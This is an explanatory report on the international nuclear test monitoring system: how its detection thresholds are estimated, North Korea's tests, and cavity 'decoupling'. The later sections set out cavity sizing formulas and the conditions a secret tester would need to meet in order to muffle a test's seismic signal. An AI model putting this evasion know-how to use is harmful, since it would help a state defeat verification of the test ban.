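Eight more stations were installed but not yet certified, and work had not started on 13. Some of the gaps are political, since the treaty assigns stations to Pakistan, which has not signed, and others are due to geography. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, so the total has probably risen since February. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes how engineers shipped about 8 tons of equipment through the Falkland Islands, crossed from South America in a sailing boat and installed the station in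 20 days. It runs on solar panels and batteries because refuelling a generator there would be difficult, and it uses half as much power as other stations. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it has now installed all the infrasound stations the treaty assigns to it.

The number of certified facilities makes the network look more complete than it is. All 11 hydroacoustic stations had certificates by the end of 2025, but the one at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean had a damaged cable. In July 2026, after repairs, CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. Stations are supposed to be online at least 98% of the time, but in 2024 average data availability was about 88% for primary seismic stations and 85% for hydroacoustic ones. Xenon detectors are further behind, with 26 of the planned 40 certified by the end of 2025.

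### Russia leaves the treaty but keeps its stations

Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States. The following month the CTBTO certified the last of the 32 monitoring facilities in Russia, Floyd said in an interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Russia still sends its data to Vienna. In 2025 the CTBTO held a course for Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow.

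Russia withdrew its ratification but not its signature, so it legally remains a member of the commission with the same access to data as before. The arrangement also suits Russia politically, since it has the same status as the United States and can still see recordings from American stations.

Voluntary cooperation can also stop when other states want the data. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed several people and released radioactivity. Over the next few days, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data. The operators reported technical failures, and the stations later resumed transmission. Because the treaty was not in force, other states could not use its procedures to demand an explanation.

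### What signatories receive now

Signatories already have access to the recordings and bulletins. The commission distributes about 14 terabytes of data and analysis a year, and it also gives some signatories computers. Seventeen signatories have set up or revived national data centres under a programme that began in 2022.

The treaty provides for four kinds of verification: the monitoring system, a formal process for asking a state to explain a suspicious event, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures. Signatories already have most of the monitoring system, but they cannot use the formal process or send inspectors until the treaty is in force. Until then, a government that sees a worrying signal can question the suspected state through ordinary diplomacy or accuse it in public, but cannot make it admit inspectors.

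Floyd says that the treaty includes measures for dealing with explosions too small for the network to detect, but that states can use them only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the lack of these measures therefore matters most for small tests.

### Who pays, and what else they get

The CTBTO's budget was $139.3 million in 2025, and member states froze it for 2026. From 1997 to 2025 they budgeted about $3.15 billion. About 18% of this went to a fund for installing and upgrading stations, so most of the cost is for keeping the system running. In 2025, the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate ageing equipment. It now plans this work over rolling 20-year periods to spread the cost.

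Member states have been slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, compared with about 95% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. States that host auxiliary seismic stations must also pay to run them, which poorer countries often struggle to do. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been covering some of those costs.

Most member states have no nuclear rival to watch, so the CTBTO offers them other uses for the data. The most practical is tsunami warning. After an undersea earthquake, a warning centre may have only minutes to decide whether a dangerous wave is coming. Monitoring stations can send their recordings straight to the centre, where staff combine them with their own data to locate and characterise the earthquake. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to receive data for this purpose. Scientists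 have also used the network to follow whales, study changes in ocean temperature and measure the effects of the 2022 volcanic eruption in Tonga.

Seismologists benefited even before the treaty's own data centre was running. Console reports that the event lists from the third trial markedly improved the earthquake catalogues of the US Geological Survey and the International Seismological Centre. But research use under the CTBTO's own access scheme is still modest, with 60 users in 13 countries at the end of 2025. These extra benefits also do not guarantee that member states will pay on time. Cuba and Peru signed tsunami agreements in 2025, but the share of dues collected fell by about a tenth that year.

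## How small an explosion can the system identify?

The CTBTO says its monitoring system can now detect tests of about 500 tons, half the size it was originally meant to detect (Floyd 2026, *High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly*). American scientists have published much lower figures. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) gave a threshold of 30 to 60 tons for most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. A later study by the academies' National Research Council, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), gave 5 to 15 tons for Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 100, mainly because they refer to different tasks, places and kinds of rock.

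These figures are all for underground tests. According to the National Research Council, the radionuclide stations would very probably detect an atmospheric explosion of less than a ton over most of the world, and an underwater explosion of one ton would also be detectable.

### Detecting, locating and identifying

A detection threshold is the size of the smallest event that a network detects with a stated probability. Seismologists usually require a 90% chance that at least three stations detect the P wave, because they need about three arrivals to estimate a location. A published detection threshold therefore applies to events that they can also roughly locate.

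The location may still be too rough to be useful. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres, so seismologists try to locate events at least that precisely. This is difficult for small events because only nearby stations record them, and the waves reach those stations through the Earth's crust, where their speed varies from place to place. American researchers used about 600,000 recorded wave paths to map these variations across Europe and Asia. With four stations, their map reduced the typical error from 32 kilometres to 15.

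Identifying an event as an explosion usually takes a stronger signal than detecting it. For distant stations, the National Academy of Sciences gives a rough rule that the identification threshold is half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold, which means three to five times the yield. Within about 1,600 kilometres, the two thresholds can be about the same, because high-frequency P and S waves still reach those stations and one good recording may be enough. But in parts of the Middle East the rock absorbs S waves more than P waves, so identification again needs a larger event.

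Recordings from Soviet Central Asia show how much nearby stations help. Western seismologists had monitored the test site in Kazakhstan from far away. After the Soviet Union broke up, they gained access to archives from closer stations and found 26 more nuclear explosions at the site, most of them below a kiloton.

Even with good stations, identification can take a long time. On 31 December 1992, seismometers detected an event of about magnitude 2.5 near Novaya Zemlya. Experts needed several months to establish that it was an earthquake.

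### Why the threshold changes with place and time

Gaebler and Ceranna, in *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network*, calculated the detection threshold for every half-degree square of the globe, using noise measurements from 2013. For each station, they estimated the smallest signal that would stand out:

smallest signal = 3 × noise / √N

where N is the number of sensors. They then worked out how large an event in each square would have to be to produce that signal at that station. The third-lowest result was the threshold for the square, since three stations must detect the event.

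Background noise greatly affects how small an event a station can detect. At the relevant frequencies, the ground at a station in the Cook Islands was about 18 times noisier than at stations in Germany and Antarctica. With the same number of sensors and at the same distance, the smallest event the island station could detect would therefore be 1.25 magnitude units larger than the smallest the others could detect.

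Gaebler and Ceranna found an average detection threshold of mb 4.0 using the primary and hydroacoustic stations. The threshold was 3.9 in the northern hemisphere and 4.2 in the southern, where stations are further apart, and it reached 4.6 in parts of the South Atlantic and Antarctica. They call their method conservative. An earlier study they cite found a threshold of 3.7 or better everywhere and 3.0 in some areas. Explosions are also easier to detect, by about 0.2 magnitude units, than the earthquakes Gaebler and Ceranna assumed.

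A distant station can record a seismic event more clearly than a nearer one. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the clearest recordings of that mb 4.8 earthquake, which struck near Lop Nur, came from stations in central Asia and Alaska. Signals were weaker at stations in China, probably because the fault sent less energy towards them.

In Gaebler and Ceranna's simulations, removing half of the primary stations at random raised the global threshold by only 0.2 units. But a cheating state would care about the stations nearest its test site, and losing those would raise the threshold more there. In 2012, Iran's certified stations were sending no data because Iran had decided not to send any until the treaty was in force.

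Gaebler and Ceranna found no difference between hours of the day or between seasons, but they averaged the noise over each month, which smooths out short disturbances. The CTBTO's threshold-monitoring software makes a new estimate every 10 seconds. For a given place and moment, it calculates when a P wave from there would reach each station. It then uses the ground motion measured at those times to estimate how large an event would have had to be for three stations to detect it.

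*Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System*, a study presented in 2025 by Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, used this software to examine the effects of two earthquakes. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen that March, the threshold rose significantly at four former nuclear test sites for about half an hour. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka on 29 July, the world's largest since 2011, and its aftershocks made the network much less sensitive to events in the same area for several hours.

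A state could in principle keep a device ready and set it off when a large earthquake struck. The state might have to wait years for an earthquake like Kamchatka's, and after a more ordinary one it would have to detonate the device within minutes.

Kværna and colleagues also see a use for threshold monitoring in disputes. If a government alleges a test at a particular place and time, the software can show how sensitive the network was at that moment. They propose adding a calculation of the largest event that could have gone unnoticed there.

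### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists measure magnitudes, while governments argue about tons. For well-confined explosions in hard rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the two are related by

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so mb is 4.45. For 500 tons,

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(0.5) = 4.45 − 0.23 ≈ 4.2

To go from magnitude to yield, one reverses the calculation. If mb is 3.5,

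log₁₀(Y) = (3.5 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −1.27

so Y is about 0.054 kilotons, or 54 tons. The formula also works well for large tests. It gives 6.1 for 150 kilotons, and the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports the same magnitude for the largest Soviet explosions under the 150-kiloton limit.

The constant 4.45 depends on how well the rock under the test site transmits P waves. The National Research Council uses 4.30 for Novaya Zemlya and 4.05 for Nevada. An explosion with an mb of 4.0 therefore has a yield of about 250 tons in Kazakhstan but 860 tons in Nevada.

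The material right around the device can matter even more. An explosion in water or wet clay transfers energy to the ground so well that it may need only a tenth of the yield, or less, to produce the same magnitude as one in hard rock. An explosion in soft rock may need ten times the yield or more. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that an mb of 3.5 corresponds to roughly 100 tons in hard rock, so the same magnitude could come from 10 tons in wet clay or 1,000 tons in soft rock.

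The multiplier, 0.75, comes from tests above about 1 kiloton. Testers buried larger devices deeper to contain the radioactivity, and deeper explosions produce weaker seismic waves for their yield. A very small test would probably not be correspondingly shallow, because its planners would still want to contain it. For explosions at a constant depth, the multiplier is 1.0. The choice hardly matters near 1 kiloton, but it matters a great deal further down:

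| mb | Yield if the multiplier is 0.75 | Yield if the multiplier is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 54 tons | 112 tons |
| 3.0 | 12 tons | 35 tons |
| 2.5 | 2.5 tons | 11 tons |

Seismologists have few recordings of explosions with known yields below 1 kiloton, and a tester can more easily change the surroundings of a small device to weaken its signal. Estimates below 100 tons are therefore much less certain than they look. A claim that a network can detect "10 tons" is based on the smallest seismic magnitude it can detect, which is then converted into an estimated yield.

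### Comparing the published thresholds

| Source | Yield | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original design aim | About 1,000 tons | Worldwide |
| National Academy of Sciences | 30–60 tons | Detection in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, in hard rock, with all primary stations working |
| National Research Council | 90–220 tons | Detection in Asia, Europe and North Africa, with the 38 primary stations sending data in late 2007 |
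| National Research Council | 220–560 tons | Detection worldwide, with the same stations |
| CTBTO (2026) | About 500 tons | Identification of events consistent with a nuclear test |

The 1-kiloton aim was informal. The people who set it had worked almost entirely with distant stations, and it became clear only later how much the system would gain from stations closer to the event.

The 2012 figures are higher than those of 2002, although the network had gone from a plan to a mostly working system. The earlier study calculated what the finished network could do. The later one relied largely on experience with an incomplete network, which could detect an mb of 3.4 in Asia, Europe and North Africa and 3.8 worldwide. It predicted that the missing stations would lower the threshold in Asia by 0.1 or 0.2 units, which would reduce its lowest estimate to between about 55 and 70 tons, close to the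 top of the 2002 range. In each of the two 2012 ranges, the lower number is for rock that transmits P waves well, as in most of Russia, and the higher is for regions such as Iran.

The CTBTO's figure of 500 tons is harder to interpret because it comes without a magnitude, a type of rock or a probability. It may be a cautious worldwide figure. In rock that transmits waves poorly, 500 tons would produce an mb of about 3.75, almost exactly the worldwide detection threshold in the 2012 study. In better rock it would produce about 4.2, which provides some of the extra margin needed for identification. In either case, the figure is compatible with a much lower detection threshold in well-monitored places.

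The organisation has also changed how it describes its abilities. In October 2025, Floyd said that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". On 6 February 2026, after the United States had accused China of a secret test, he said that the system could detect tests of about 500 tons or more. Eleven days later, he gave the same figure for identifying them. The network can hardly have changed much in four months, so the new wording describes the same system more carefully. In April he told reporters that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tons, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

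A state planning a small test would also have to consider other countries' instruments. The United States runs its own monitoring system, which the National Research Council judges superior to the international one, though its exact capabilities are secret. Thousands of other seismometers monitor earthquakes, and in many regions they can detect events down to magnitude 3 or lower.

### Searching for a known waveform

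Seismologists can find weaker signals if they know what to look for. Two explosions a short distance apart send waves through the same rock to the same station, so their recordings have nearly the same pattern of peaks and troughs, even if one is much smaller. In waveform correlation, software takes the recording of an earlier event as a template and slides it along the new data. At each position it calculates

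c = Σ(x × y) / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x is the template and y the new recording, sample by sample. If the two have exactly the same shape, c is 1. If they are unrelated, it is close to zero. The size of the signal cancels out, so a small copy of a large event can still produce a high c. The data centre's ordinary detector ignores the shape.

Kitov reports that this method can find a signal a tenth as large as the surrounding computer-generated noise. He says it lowers the detection threshold by a factor of ten, or one magnitude unit. In Asia, that would lower the threshold from mb 3.4 to about 2.4, which corresponds to an explosion of roughly 9 tons in good hard rock.

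Real data suggest a smaller gain overall. By reviewing events found by waveform correlation, the data centre's analysts could add 50 to 70% to the number in the official bulletin. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each unit decrease in magnitude, so a threshold one unit lower should produce about ten times as many events. An increase of 50 to 70% therefore corresponds to a threshold only about 0.2 units lower. The full tenfold gain is probably a best case, for places with a very good template.

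A template can detect only events close to the one it came from. The new event has to be within several kilometres of the old one for stations up to a few hundred kilometres away, and within tens of kilometres for more distant stations. If a state tested at a new site, seismologists would have no template from an earlier explosion there. Waves from other earthquakes in real noise can also resemble the template, so the method works poorly after a large earthquake with many aftershocks.

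Kitov shows that the bulletin could be improved. In a large area around Lop Nur, the number of recorded events no longer rises as expected below about mb 4.0, so the bulletin must be missing many smaller ones. That threshold is well above the 3.4 that the National Research Council gives for Asia. The two figures measure different things, since three stations can detect a signal without the software or the analysts combining the detections into an event.

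Known test sites are the easiest places to monitor closely, even without templates. Researchers at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, combined four arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen and tuned them to Novaya Zemlya. They knew when a P wave from the site would reach each array, so they could ignore most waves from elsewhere. On one day in February 1998, the threshold was usually about magnitude 1.8, although a distant earthquake raised it to 3.1 for about 10 minutes. Over longer periods it was between 2.0 and 2.5, the basis for the estimate of 5 to 15 tons.

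The international system does less well there because the Spitsbergen array, usually the most sensitive of the four, is only an auxiliary station. The National Research Council puts the threshold for Lop Nur at magnitude 2.8, or about 20 tons. It adds that the threshold could be about 5 tons if states agreed to place instruments at test sites.

These thresholds assume a 90% chance of detection. A state that wanted to keep its test secret would hardly accept a 50% chance of being caught. The National Research Council estimates that to lower the chance to 10%, the state would have to reduce the yield by a further factor of about 2.5. At Novaya Zemlya, this would limit it to roughly 2 to 6 tons unless it found a way to muffle the explosion.

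### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only state that has declared a nuclear test since 1998. The yields below are estimates by Yao and colleagues (2018), listed in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.48 | Found |
| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | None reported |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | Found |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | None reported |
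| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | Inconclusive |

North Korea's first test was the hardest to identify because it had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 4.1 and there was no earlier test nearby for comparison. The ratio of P to S waves clearly identified it as an explosion. The older method, which compares body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes, also separated it from earthquakes, but less clearly than for tests elsewhere. According to CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests*, 94 seismic stations recorded the 2013 test, and member states had data before North Korea announced it.

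Yields proved much harder to estimate. For the 2009 test, SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, lists magnitudes from 4.52, measured by the data centre in Vienna, to 5.0, measured by a Russian agency. The hard-rock formula converts these to 1.2 and 5.4 kilotons, both below Yao and colleagues' estimate. Depth probably explains part of the gap. Yao and colleagues place the explosion 690 metres down, and the formula does not allow for a test buried unusually deep for its size.

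Yield was also uncertain for a much larger explosion, North Korea's September 2017 test. The CTBTO revised the test's magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1 (*September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*), which by the same formula raises the yield estimate from 63 to 158 kilotons. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* reports published estimates ranging from 50 kilotons to 1 megaton.

Xenon confirmed only two of North Korea's six explosions as nuclear. In 2013, stations in Japan and Russia detected the gas, and the CTBTO announced the result ten weeks after the test. In 2017, South Korea reported xenon-133 in local samples, but the CTBTO could not link its own detections to the explosion. A larger test does not necessarily release more gas. After the explosion, the rock around the cavity springs back and squeezes cracks shut, which may seal a large test better than a small one. The missing xenon left little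 doubt that the tests were nuclear, because the North Korean government had announced every one.

The six North Korean tests support the CTBTO's claim for about 500 tons, since the system detected even the smallest, which had almost exactly that yield. But the tests were fairly easy to identify, because North Korea wanted the world to know about them and has an earthquake above magnitude 4 only once every few years, compared with about one a week in Iran.

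There is much less evidence about explosions below 500 tons. India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, but nearby stations detected neither. Those stations had recorded a large Indian test two days earlier, so seismologists could calculate that any signal on 13 May must have been at least 500 times smaller. They could not tell whether the explosions were tiny or had not happened.

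## Can an underground cavity hide a nuclear test?

A state can weaken the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test by exploding the device in a large cavity instead of packing it tightly in rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity made a 380-ton nuclear explosion look about 70 times smaller than it was. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that a state could not reliably hide a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons in this way, but some specialists think the limit is higher. Only a few nuclear explosions have taken place in cavities, so both sides have to extrapolate from little evidence.

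### How a cavity weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, rock or sand fills the space around the device. The explosion vaporises and melts the nearest rock, crushes the rock beyond it and pushes all of it outward. This sudden push produces strong seismic waves. In the Rainier test of 1957, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada, rock 110 metres away moved 15 centimetres.

In a large cavity, the explosion first heats the air, and its energy spreads through the whole space. The pressure settles at roughly

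pressure = 0.18 × yield / volume

with the yield in joules, the volume in cubic metres and the pressure in pascals. The number 0.18 comes from the estimates of a panel of American scientists who assessed the idea in March 1959. Its chairman, Berkner, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, gave a pressure of 50 atmospheres for 1 kiloton in 150,000 cubic metres. A sphere with a radius of 25 metres holds only about 65,000 cubic metres, so in that case 1 kiloton would produce about 115 atmospheres.

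Rock touching the device would experience millions of atmospheres. At about 100, the wall of a deep cavity can behave elastically, which means that it stretches slightly and springs back without cracking. The theory of elasticity then gives the outward movement of the rock at a distance r from the centre:

movement = pressure × R³ / (4 × G × r²)

where R is the radius of the cavity and G is the stiffness of the rock. But the pressure is proportional to the yield divided by R³, so R cancels out. Doubling the yield doubles the movement, while enlarging the cavity makes no difference once the wall is elastic.

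For a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity, with G at about 10¹⁰ pascals, the formula gives a movement of 0.6 millimetres at 110 metres. The rock at Rainier moved about 240 times as far. The comparison is rough because the two rocks differ and seismic waves also depend on how quickly the rock moves. Still, it explains why physicists expected such large reductions. Berkner's panel calculated a reduction by a factor of about 700 for hard rock.

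The decoupling factor is how many times smaller an explosion in a cavity looks than the same explosion packed in rock. With a factor of 70, a 1-kiloton test looks like a packed explosion of about 14 tons, and its magnitude falls by log₁₀(70), or 1.85. In the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the magnitude would drop from 4.45 to 2.6.

### How large the cavity has to be

Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist who helped work out the method in 1959, proposed keeping the pressure in the cavity to no more than half the pressure from the weight of the rock above. That weight counteracts the outward push of the hot gas. A kilometre down in salt, the overlying rock exerts about 210 atmospheres, so the limit for the gas is about 105. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, specified 70,000 cubic metres of cavity per kiloton at this depth, which for one kiloton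 is a sphere with a radius of 25.6 metres.

To keep the pressure the same, a device with twice the yield needs twice the volume. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the radius grows only with the cube root of the yield:

R = R₁ × Y^(1/3)

Here R₁ is the cavity radius for 1 kiloton, and Y is the yield in kilotons. Latter's rule gives an R₁ of about 25 metres. A value near 20 metres may also work, since the 1966 experiment exceeded his pressure limit by a factor of 1.8 and still decoupled almost fully. The cube root of 5 is 1.71, so the radius for a 5-kiloton test is between 34 and 43 metres.

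| Yield | Radius | Volume | Salt to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kilotons | 9–12 m | 3,400–6,500 m³ | 7,000–14,000 tons |
| 1 kiloton | 20–25 m | 34,000–65,000 m³ | 74,000–144,000 tons |
| 5 kilotons | 34–43 m | 168,000–327,000 m³ | 370,000–720,000 tons |

The National Research Council gives a diameter of 73 metres for a 5-kiloton test at a depth of 900 metres, which is within this range. A 20-storey building would fit inside such a cavity. A deeper cavity could be smaller because the rock above it is heavier, but salt flows slowly under pressure and closes cavities that are too deep.

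### What the experiments measured

| Experiment | Rock | Explosions in cavities | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, United States, 1959–60 | Salt | 9–900 kg, chemical | 100–120, lower in overloaded cavities |
| Soviet series, Kirghizia, 1960 | Limestone | 0.1–6 tons, chemical | About 10 for a 1-ton charge |
| Sterling, Mississippi, 1966 | Salt | 380 tons, nuclear | About 72 |
| Azgir, Kazakhstan, 1976 | Salt | 8–10 kilotons, nuclear | 12–15 |
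| Mill Yard, Nevada, 1985 | Soft rock | Small, nuclear | Uncertain |
| P Tunnel, Nevada, 2026 | Volcanic tuff | About 16 tons planned, chemical | Not published |

In the Cowboy series, American scientists fired eight charges in two spherical cavities in a salt dome and nine packed charges for comparison. The cavities were 3.7 and 9.1 metres across and about 240 metres underground. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* reports that the cavities reduced seismic waves by a factor of 100, measured 4 to 7 kilometres away, while Latter gives a factor of 120.

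Overloading the smaller cavity did not stop decoupling, although some physicists had expected it to fail completely once the wall stopped behaving elastically. A charge of about 450 kilograms produced some 15 times the pressure that the elastic limit allowed, yet the decoupling factor was still about 30. Doubling the charge halved the factor. Latter concluded that a state could explode 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 and still escape detection by the network that experts had proposed in Geneva in 1958.

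Soviet scientists carried out their own series of explosions in the summer of 1960, in a uranium mine in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Western researchers learned the details only in the 1990s. *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996) describes ten packed explosions and 12 in chambers about 290 metres down. A 1-ton charge in a chamber with a radius of 2.88 metres moved the surrounding limestone about a tenth as far as a packed charge did. The chamber was slightly too small by the standard of the 1966 experiment, so a larger one might have reduced the motion further.

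The Soviet series also included long, narrow chambers. Murphy and colleagues found that at low frequencies, a chamber at least six times as long as it was wide weakened the waves as much as a sphere of the same volume did. This helps a tester, who could dig something more like a tunnel than a sphere.

The first nuclear test of the method took place in 1966, when American scientists exploded the 380-ton Sterling device in a cavity about 17 metres in radius. Salmon, a packed 5.3-kiloton test, had created the cavity in 1964, 828 metres down in a Mississippi salt dome. Calculations made shortly before Sterling had predicted that the cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72. A later analysis found that some of the salt had deformed permanently as far as 80 metres from the centre, and concluded that a bigger cavity would not have raised the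 factor above about 70.

The Azgir explosion of 1976 is the only known test of the method above 1 kiloton. Soviet scientists set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion five years earlier. The cavity was 74 metres across, large enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons. Because the two explosions happened in the same place, comparing them gives an estimate of the cavity's effect. The first had a magnitude of 6.06 and the second 4.06, so the waves from the first were 100 times larger, while its yield was only 6.4 to 8 times larger. Dividing 100 by the ratio of the yields gives an estimate that the cavity made the waves 12.5 to 15.6 times smaller, close to the National Research Council's factor of 12 to 15.

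The National Research Council reports that many seismic stations in Europe and Asia recorded this explosion clearly, as did stations as far away as Canada. These measurements contradict Kitov's claim that the cavity hid the explosion from seismic observers outside the Soviet Union. News reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

Azgir also casts doubt on claims about overloaded cavities. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling predict a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times the measured value. According to the National Research Council, the factor drops steeply once the pressure in the cavity exceeds the weight of the rock above. Latter's 20-kiloton test in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kilotons would have been much more overloaded than Azgir.

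Mill Yard, an American test in 1985, added little evidence about decoupling. The device exploded in a hemispherical chamber with a radius of 11 metres, but experts disagree about how well the chamber decoupled the explosion.

The United States took up the question again with Physics Experiment 1, a series of chemical explosions and related experiments at the Nevada test site. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, carried out the packed explosion in P Tunnel on 18 October 2023, as NNSA (2023) announced. The charge was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Seismometers at least 300 kilometres away recorded the explosion.

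*A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott et al., 2024) describes plans to explode two identical charges in hemispherical chambers. The larger chamber, with a radius of 11 metres, should decouple its charge fully, and the smaller, with a radius of 3.8 metres, only partly. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a chemical explosion in the same tunnel to study decoupling. NNSA (2026) does not give the chamber's size, but the place, year and purpose match the plan for the larger chamber. The partly decoupled explosion was due in 2027.

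The agency has not published a decoupling factor for the September explosion. When it does, seismologists will be able to compare two equal charges in the same kind of rock using modern instruments. The chamber described in the plan also has the same shape and radius as Mill Yard's, so the new data may help settle how well that test decoupled. The data will be less informative about salt, or about explosions a hundred times larger. The experiments also release tracer gases, so scientists can compare how gas escapes through rock after packed and decoupled explosions. Arena (2025) reports in *Explosive evidence* that the 2023 explosion had already changed scientists' ideas about how carbon monoxide moves through the rock there.

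### What a secret tester would have to get right

The National Academy of Sciences lists ten questions that a state would have to answer before relying on a cavity, several of them about the site. Salt is the best material because it has few cracks and miners can dissolve it with water, but many states lack enough of it in the right place. The National Research Council reports widespread deposits in China and Iran but none known in North Korea. The established test sites in Russia, China, India and Pakistan don't have thick salt.

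A state could reuse a cavity from an old nuclear explosion, as the Americans and Soviets did. But making such a cavity takes a packed explosion 14 to 20 times as large as the test it can later hide. The Soviet Union left eight cavities suitable for fully decoupling at least 1 kiloton, the largest for 4.2 kilotons, and all eight are now in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The cavities in Russia are smaller and can fully decouple at most 0.9 kilotons. Seismologists know where all these cavities are, and earthquakes are rare in those areas, so even a small event would attract attention.

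To dig a new cavity in secret, the tester must remove a great deal of material without satellites or informants noticing. The salt removed for a 1-kiloton test would fill several thousand lorries. The tester could dissolve the salt instead, but would then have to find a large supply of water, dispose of the brine and pump the cavity dry. The National Academy of Sciences accepts that techniques exist for hiding the removed material. Berkner's panel estimated that a cavity of a million cubic metres would take six months to a year to make and cost 4 to 7 million dollars at 1959 prices. The cost is therefore unlikely to stop a government that already has nuclear weapons.

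Radioactive gas may be harder to hide than seismic waves. A cavity weakens the waves but doesn't reduce the radioactivity the device produces. In a cavity built for a 1-kiloton test, hot gas at about 150 atmospheres would press on some 8,000 square metres of wall, and any crack could let it out. Hard rock contains cracks of all sizes, and the National Academy of Sciences says that key methods for sealing in a packed explosion don't work for a decoupled one. Long chambers make the problem worse because they have more wall for the same volume, and part of it is closer to the device. At Mill Yard, workers released 5.9 curies of radioactivity into the atmosphere when they cleared the tunnel. Kitov thinks a 1-kiloton test could escape seismic detection but expects leaking gas to reveal one in hard rock.

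The tester also has to predict the yield of a device that may never have been tested. If a device expected to yield 1 kiloton produced 3, it would overload the cavity, and the seismic waves would grow by much more than a factor of three. A cautious tester could dig a larger cavity, but would then have more excavated material to hide.

Nearby seismometers also make a test in a cavity harder to hide, because decoupling works less well at high frequencies. A packed explosion moves a large region of rock, which limits how much high-frequency energy it produces. The wall of a cavity acts as a smaller, sharper source. For a 10-kiloton explosion, the strength of the waves starts to fall above about 2 cycles per second if the device is packed, but only above 12.5 if it is decoupled. The decoupling factor therefore drops from 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles per second. For 1 kiloton,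 it drops to 30 at about 15 cycles per second and to 10 at about 25. Where rock transmits waves well, including most of Russia and the area around China's test site, seismometers that are fairly close often record frequencies up to 20 cycles per second.

Nobody has published measurements from a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock. Chemical explosions have typically given decoupling factors of 10 to 30, according to the National Academy of Sciences. With a factor of 30, a 1-kiloton test would look like a packed explosion of 33 tons instead of 14 tons.

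A state would also need everyone involved to keep quiet, perhaps through several tests, since one may not be enough to develop a weapon.

### How large a test could be hidden

The simplest estimate of the largest test a cavity could hide is the detection threshold multiplied by the decoupling factor. A threshold of 100 tons and a factor of 70 give 7 kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences rejected this figure as implausible because the tester would have to overcome all the other obstacles at the same time. It concluded that a state could hope to reliably hide 1 or 2 kilotons at most. It also judged that only a state with extensive experience of nuclear devices and access to a suitable site could attempt such a test.

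In 2012, the National Research Council's seismology subcommittee went further, arguing that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 were "not credible" for the countries that most concern the United States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them. At Novaya Zemlya, the international network could detect a packed explosion of about 15 tons, which produces roughly the same seismic signal as a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test.

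Others think these judgments underestimate what engineers can excavate. USGS's *Geologic Constraints on Cavity Decoupling*, a 2001 study by the geologist William Leith, lists countries that have dissolved caverns in salt and examples of very wide excavations in hard rock. Companies have dug very large cavities in salt domes to store oil, gas and waste. Leith and another specialist, Turnbull, argued that such cavities could hide tests much larger than 1 kiloton, though Turnbull agreed that the method was impractical above 10 kilotons. Murphy and colleagues called decoupling "the greatest challenge to effective seismic monitoring" of a test ban. Kitov still holds that the international network's detection threshold is too high to detect a weapon-sized test in a cavity.

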